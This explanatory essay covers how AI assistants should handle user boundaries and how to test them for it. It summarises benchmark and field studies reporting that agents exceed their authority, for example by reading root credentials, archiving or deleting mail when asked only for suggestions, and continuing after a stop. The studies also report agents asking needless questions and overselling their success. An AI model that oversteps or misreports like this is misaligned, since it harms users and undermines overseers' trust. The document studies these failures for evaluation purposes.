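If an assistant presents a company's rule as concern for the user's comfort, it makes a claim about the user that may be false. The opposite mistake is to tell a user that an action is impossible when the only obstacle is a rule they set and forgot, which they could quickly change if they knew it was there.

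OpenAI's examples are inconsistent on this point. In one that handles it well, a user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica. In the approved reply, the assistant cites OpenAI's policy, says it may change, and offers help with other parts of the story. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation. It also rejects a reply that defends the ban as the assistant's own conclusion, and one in which the user talks the assistant out of the rule.

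In another example, a user asks a company's recipe app for sports news. The approved reply describes recipes as the assistant's "area of expertise". The model could probably discuss sport, but the company has told it to stick to cooking. The harm is trivial here, but the same wording in a medical or banking app could leave a customer thinking that no assistant can answer their question.

An assistant may have reason to withhold part of its explanation, because a company may want its instructions to stay private and a detailed account of a safety rule can help someone get round it. Under OpenAI's general approach, an assistant shouldn't quietly apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, and should acknowledge a conflict in broad terms. "This app doesn't allow that" is broad enough for nearly every case.

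OpenAI makes an exception for people who probe for dangerous information, for instance by listing chemicals and asking whether anyone combines them in a certain way. The assistant may say it isn't aware of any such use, even if it is, because a refusal would confirm the guess. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and expects such cases to be extremely rare. But a worker who has found those chemicals stored together might take the reply as reassurance. The assistant could avoid this by giving everyone who asks the same warning about mixing unknown chemicals, whether or not their guess is right.

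### Check-ins the user has declined

The difference between a user's boundary and a developer's limit also matters when an assistant asks about a user's wellbeing. Suppose a user is writing a eulogy for their father, and the assistant asks how they are coping and mentions bereavement groups. The user replies, "I'm all right, let's just finish this." They have declined the check-in, and the assistant should return to the eulogy.

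In most disagreements about what is good for the user, OpenAI already requires the assistant to respect the user's decision once they understand its concern. If the assistant thinks a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, it may say so briefly, but it must never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". In one example, a user who is saving for a home says they are quitting their job tomorrow and asks for help with a resignation letter. The assistant first reminds them of their savings goal. If they still want the letter, it should write it without bringing up the goal again.

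A user who says "I'm all right" may not be, but asking three more times is more likely to irritate them than to get a better answer, as with repeated requests to delete newsletters. It may also teach them to leave their feelings out of future messages, which would give the assistant less to go on if something were seriously wrong.

Neither a sad sentence in a eulogy nor another hour of work is a reason for the assistant to ask again. But if the user writes that they don't want to go on living, that is new information, and the assistant should respond to it whatever the user said earlier. Under OpenAI's rules, users can't switch off the duty to respond to a credible risk to someone's life, so this is a limit set by the developer.

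The assistant can be open about this from the start. When the user declines the first check-in, it might reply, "I won't keep asking, but I will bring it up if you tell me you're in danger." The user then knows what their refusal covers. If the assistant later has to raise the subject, it should point to the words that prompted it, so the user can see why.

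## Testing whether an assistant respects boundaries

An assistant may promise to stop asking and then ask again, or delete messages that its developer's rules tell it to keep. Anyone deciding whether to give it access to an inbox needs to know how it behaves in practice. A tester can invent a user, decide in advance what that user is willing to let the assistant do, and check the assistant's actions against those decisions. This isn't possible with a real person, whose internal consent nobody can observe. The test's usefulness depends on how well the tester understands what real users want.

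### What to count

| Measure | What counts as an error | Scenarios that test it | Example from the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | Taking a step the user isn't willing to have taken | The assistant should ask or hold back | Deleting newsletters when the user asked for suggestions |
| Needless questions | Asking about a step the user has plainly agreed to | The assistant should go ahead | "May I open your inbox?" |
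| Stretched yes | Relying on a yes that the user gave for something else | The user has given an earlier, narrower yes | Treating Monday's approval as covering Friday's newsletters |
| Missed changes | Carrying on as before when the goal, data, audience or mood has changed | Something relevant changes midway | Sending private notes to a new reader |
| Work after a stop | Starting any action after the user's message arrives | The user says stop | Moving 40 more messages to the trash |

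Each measure is the number of errors divided by the number of scenarios that test for them. Dividing by all the scenarios would make an assistant look safer just because few of them tested for that error. Applying a yes too broadly and missing a change in the user's boundaries can both lead to unwanted actions, so the tester should count each error under only one heading.

Testers should measure how much an assistant does after it is told to stop, counting both the actions it takes and the time it keeps working. Suppose it takes one more action in 19 tests and 400 more in the twentieth. The average is about 21 and the median is 1, so a tester who looked only at those figures would miss the serious failure in the last test. A tester should report the median, the worst case and the number of runs in which the assistant never stopped.

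None of the four benchmarks discussed below measures this, so testers may have to build their own scenarios. They should vary when and how they tell the assistant to stop, and include indirect wording such as "not those, they're my tax records". They should also count actions by sub-agents.

### Why one score misleads

Anthropic says it wants Claude to strike a balance between pausing too often and too rarely. A single score can't show where an assistant falls between the two. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and the assistant should ask a question in 50 of them. An assistant that always asks and one that never asks both score 50%, although the first is tiresome and the second is dangerous. If the assistant should ask in only ten scenarios, the one that never asks scores 90% even though it oversteps in all ten.

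Tests of over-refusal need two numbers for the same reason, since a model that refuses everything never helps a criminal.

Changing an assistant's threshold for asking can reduce one error but increase the other. To reduce both, the assistant has to get better at telling the two kinds of scenario apart. A tester who reports both error rates for a new version can see whether it has improved in this way or only changed its threshold.

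### Limits that nobody stated

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when instructions are ambiguous or incomplete. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version stated the goal, the context and the constraints, including what the agent may access and what needs approval. In each of the other six, one of these three elements was ambiguous or missing.

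They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Three attempts at each version made 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the results for four of the seven versions.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
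| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents nearly always respected constraints that the instructions stated in full. They asked for information in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, but in only 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. Not knowing what to leave alone doesn't prevent an agent from finishing a task the way not knowing the goal usually does.

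The 4.7% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers scored agents against rules the agents had never seen, and tempted them with tools that gave access to protected information. Some of the resulting violations would still worry a user. One combination of model and harness completed a bucket-creation task in all six runs, three with full instructions and three without the constraints, but it read the account profile and root credentials only in the three without the constraints. Under an affirmative standard, the lack of a prohibition isn't permission. The 46.6% figure is fairer evidence of poor judgement, since those agents had the rule in some form.

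An assistant's finished work may not show that it crossed a boundary. On one log-analysis task, a model produced 12 byte-identical reports, although it had opened secret material in some of the runs. A tester therefore has to check the record of the assistant's actions as well as its finished work.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the same system's average result under full instructions. If *C* is 1 for a run that asked and 0 for one that didn't, *J* is the run's actual result and *F* is that average, the estimate for each run is:

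(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

With a missing goal, the share of runs that succeeded on both counts rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. With ambiguous constraints, compliance rose only from 46.6% to 50.8%, because so few agents had asked. How often agents asked also varied by harness. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, so a model that often asks in one product may not in another.

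### Exceeding the user's authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the inbox case. Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing important, yet the researchers count this as a failure because she had asked only for suggestions. Their test, AuthorizationBench, treats exceeding permission as a fault in itself, much as Dougherty separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is.

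Researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they listed the instruction, what counted as finishing, and one or more actions that would go too far. The agent could always finish without taking those actions, but nothing prevented it from taking them. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

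Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but this goes further than the evidence. The tasks came from known failures and put agents under pressure, so ordinary tasks may produce fewer oversteps. But the test also counted only the actions on each task's list and missed any others. The rate is more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will overstep for a particular user.

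Agents overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs, so completing a task doesn't show that an agent respected boundaries. Extra reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so testing only for attacks would miss many oversteps.

In a further 91 pairs, one overstep would directly harm safety or privacy and the other would not. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful cases and 20.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. An assistant following the ask-or-act rule should become much more careful as the possible loss grows, but these agents barely did.

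Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may have helped, but agents that were more cautious in some runs for other reasons could also have asked more and overstepped less in those runs. The simulated user was always available and refused every proposal that went too far, whereas people who answer many prompts are less reliable. The researchers also did not penalise needless questions, so an agent that asked before every step could have done very well.

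### Confirmation and changes of plan

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 516 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps. Agents usually needed the user's help to succeed. Some requests have several possible meanings, some turn out to be impossible, and some need confirmation before the agent continues, while 210 of the tasks combine these difficulties.

In one task, a user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the price of the items he listed. The agent should point this out before ordering. The user then checks with the brother, who had forgotten to mention a shredder.

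A language model played the user and could give only the answers written for each task. If the agent asked anything else, the simulated user deflected the question or told the agent to decide for itself. To succeed, an agent had to ask every necessary question and leave the apps in the right state.

The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of all tasks, 60.8% of those that needed only confirmation, and 35.7% of the combined ones. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, but on 78.1% when it received the user's answers in advance, so much of the difficulty was in getting and using those answers. Newer models have since replaced both, so the agents' mistakes are more informative than their scores.

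On tasks they completed correctly, agents asked all the necessary questions, and 80% to 91% of their questions were necessary. On failed tasks, they asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of their questions were unnecessary. Because the failing agents had both problems, a lower threshold for asking would not have fixed them.

Chen and colleagues also found several ways for an agent to fail:

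- It doesn't notice that anything is missing.
- It notices, then invents the missing detail.
- It asks a question too vague for the user to answer usefully.
- It gets a good answer but forgets an earlier requirement.
- It asks several questions together and mixes up the answers.

Counting an agent's questions would reveal only some of these failures. If an agent asks which shirt to return, is told "the red one" and returns the blue one, it has asked properly but still acted without consent.

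The main score doesn't penalise extra questions, because the designers didn't want to punish reasonable ones they had not foreseen. It also doesn't show whether an agent behaves consistently across variations of the same scenario. The best agent completed 48.6% of the individual tasks but handled every variation correctly in only 30.2% of scenarios. A user who has seen an assistant ask before one purchase therefore can't rely on it to ask before the next.

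Some confirmation tasks may also be easier than inferring an unstated boundary. If the user has told the agent to check with them if the price rises, the agent has to remember that instruction but doesn't have to work out that the user would want to be asked.

### When users want different amounts of asking

Whether a question is needless depends partly on the user. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 preferences about how an agent should work, including how often it should ask for confirmation. Each simulated user had one preference and showed it only through their behaviour. Four models each worked through 283 test cases twice, once with generic instructions and once with a sample of past conversation and an instruction to infer the user's preferences from it.

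Judges rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent's conduct matched the user's preference. The average rose from 3.28 to 3.88, or 18.5%. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 32.2% and Kimi K2 by only 4.1%. Because the agents received the history and the instruction together, the experiment can't show how much each one helped.

The researchers used the same four models they were testing as judges. Each judge was unreliable on its own, but their average was steadier. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their ratings on this measure correlated with the models' at 0.75. That is encouraging, but the volunteers were judging how well an agent had suited someone else, and no real users rated how well it had suited them.

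A tester can run the same task with two invented users, one who wants to confirm each step and one who wants to see only the result. The first user might welcome a question that the second finds needless. But a preference for fewer questions isn't permission for more serious actions, so the tester should count a permanent deletion that neither user has authorised as unwanted for both.

### What people do with real agents

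Simulated users are patient and predictable, so testers also need evidence from real ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervised Claude Code up to early 2026. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

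Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. These figures also predate Anthropic's switch to automated approval by default. An interruption may come too late to stop a permanent deletion, which the user could have refused if asked to approve it first.

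Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | It was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
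| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was to get approval. The listed reasons account for 68% of users' interruptions, and none of them is that Claude did something the user hadn't agreed to. Such cases could be among the corrections, the complaints about Claude doing too much, or the remaining 32%. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often Claude takes unwanted actions.

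For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted.

The two groups of users differ, and the studies may also count stops differently. Anthropic's list includes pauses to gather test results, which another researcher might not call a request for clarification. Anyone comparing two products should use the same definition for both before concluding that one asks for clarification more often.

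Users in SWE-chat also pushed back after about 46% of prompts. This too is a poor measure of overstepping, because it includes reports that the code didn't work, and an agent can write a bug without exceeding its instructions.

### What logs leave out

Some users may dislike an action but say nothing, perhaps because fixing it is quicker than complaining. Others never notice it, or stop using the assistant. All of them can look like satisfied users in a log.

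SWE-chat reveals some of this silent disagreement because it links conversations to the code that developers saved. Developers discarded nearly 30% of the code agents wrote, whether or not they complained about it. An email assistant could similarly record when users move archived messages back to the inbox. Neither proves that the user objected, since someone may be happy that an agent tried an idea but not want to keep the result.

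Baumann and colleagues also calculated how much missing sessions might lower their average success score, which was 73.2 out of 100. If users had abandoned 10% of all sessions without leaving a log, and those sessions scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. If the share were 30%, the average would be 51.2.

Recorded approvals can be misleading, since most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. An agent's own account of its work can be misleading too. Baumann and colleagues cite a Transluce analysis that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

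A better method is to pick actions at random, including ones that drew no complaint, and ask users soon afterwards whether they would have refused them. If 1,000 actions drew no complaint, and users say they would have refused eight of a random 100 of them, then about 80 of the 1,000 were probably unwanted. The question should describe the action before its outcome, because people who know the outcome tend to reinterpret what came before it.

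### A worked audit

An auditor can't rely on random sampling alone, because the most harmful actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, so a random sample of 200 actions would include one or two. The auditor should also write scenarios that test each kind of error.

The results in this example are invented. Two email assistants go through the same 200 scenarios. As in the earlier inbox example, a question counts as 1 unit of harm, a mistake the user can undo as 5, and a wrongful permanent deletion as 500.

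| Error | Scenarios | Harm per error | Errors by assistant A | Errors by assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless question | 80 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| Unwanted action the user can undo | 30 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Unwanted permanent deletion | 20 | 500 | 0 | 2 |
| Stretched yes | 30 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Missed change | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Work after a stop | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total errors | 200 | | 30 | 30 |
| Total harm | | | 54 | 1,124 |

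Both assistants made 30 errors, so a single score would be 85% for each. But B did about 21 times as much harm as A, nearly all of it through two permanent deletions. Without those, B's total would still be 124 units, more than twice A's. The result also doesn't depend much on the value given to a needless question, since B would do less harm than A only if that value were more than about 54 units, over ten times the value for a wrongly archived email.

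The comparison could reverse in daily use, where routine steps are far more common than in the audit. A asked needlessly in 30% of the routine scenarios and B in 5%. Over 1,000 routine steps in a month, A would ask 300 needless questions and B would ask 50, so A's questions would do 250 more units of harm. B wrongly deleted messages in 10% of the scenarios that tested for this, so each such situation adds an expected 50 units of harm. Leaving the other errors aside, B does less harm for a user who faces fewer than five of these situations a month.

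That calculation makes A look better than it is, because it leaves out approval fatigue. The buyer could also use B with a mail program that rejects any permanent deletion without a recorded approval. This would prevent the most serious errors and keep the number of questions low.

The auditor should run more deletion scenarios before recommending either assistant. Even if both assistants were equally prone to wrongful deletions, two such deletions would come from the same assistant nearly half the time. A's clean record in 20 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500, the auditor would need about 1,500 runs without a wrongful deletion. Those runs should vary the wording, the messages and when the opportunity to delete arises, because an assistant that passes one scenario 1,500 times may still fail a different one.
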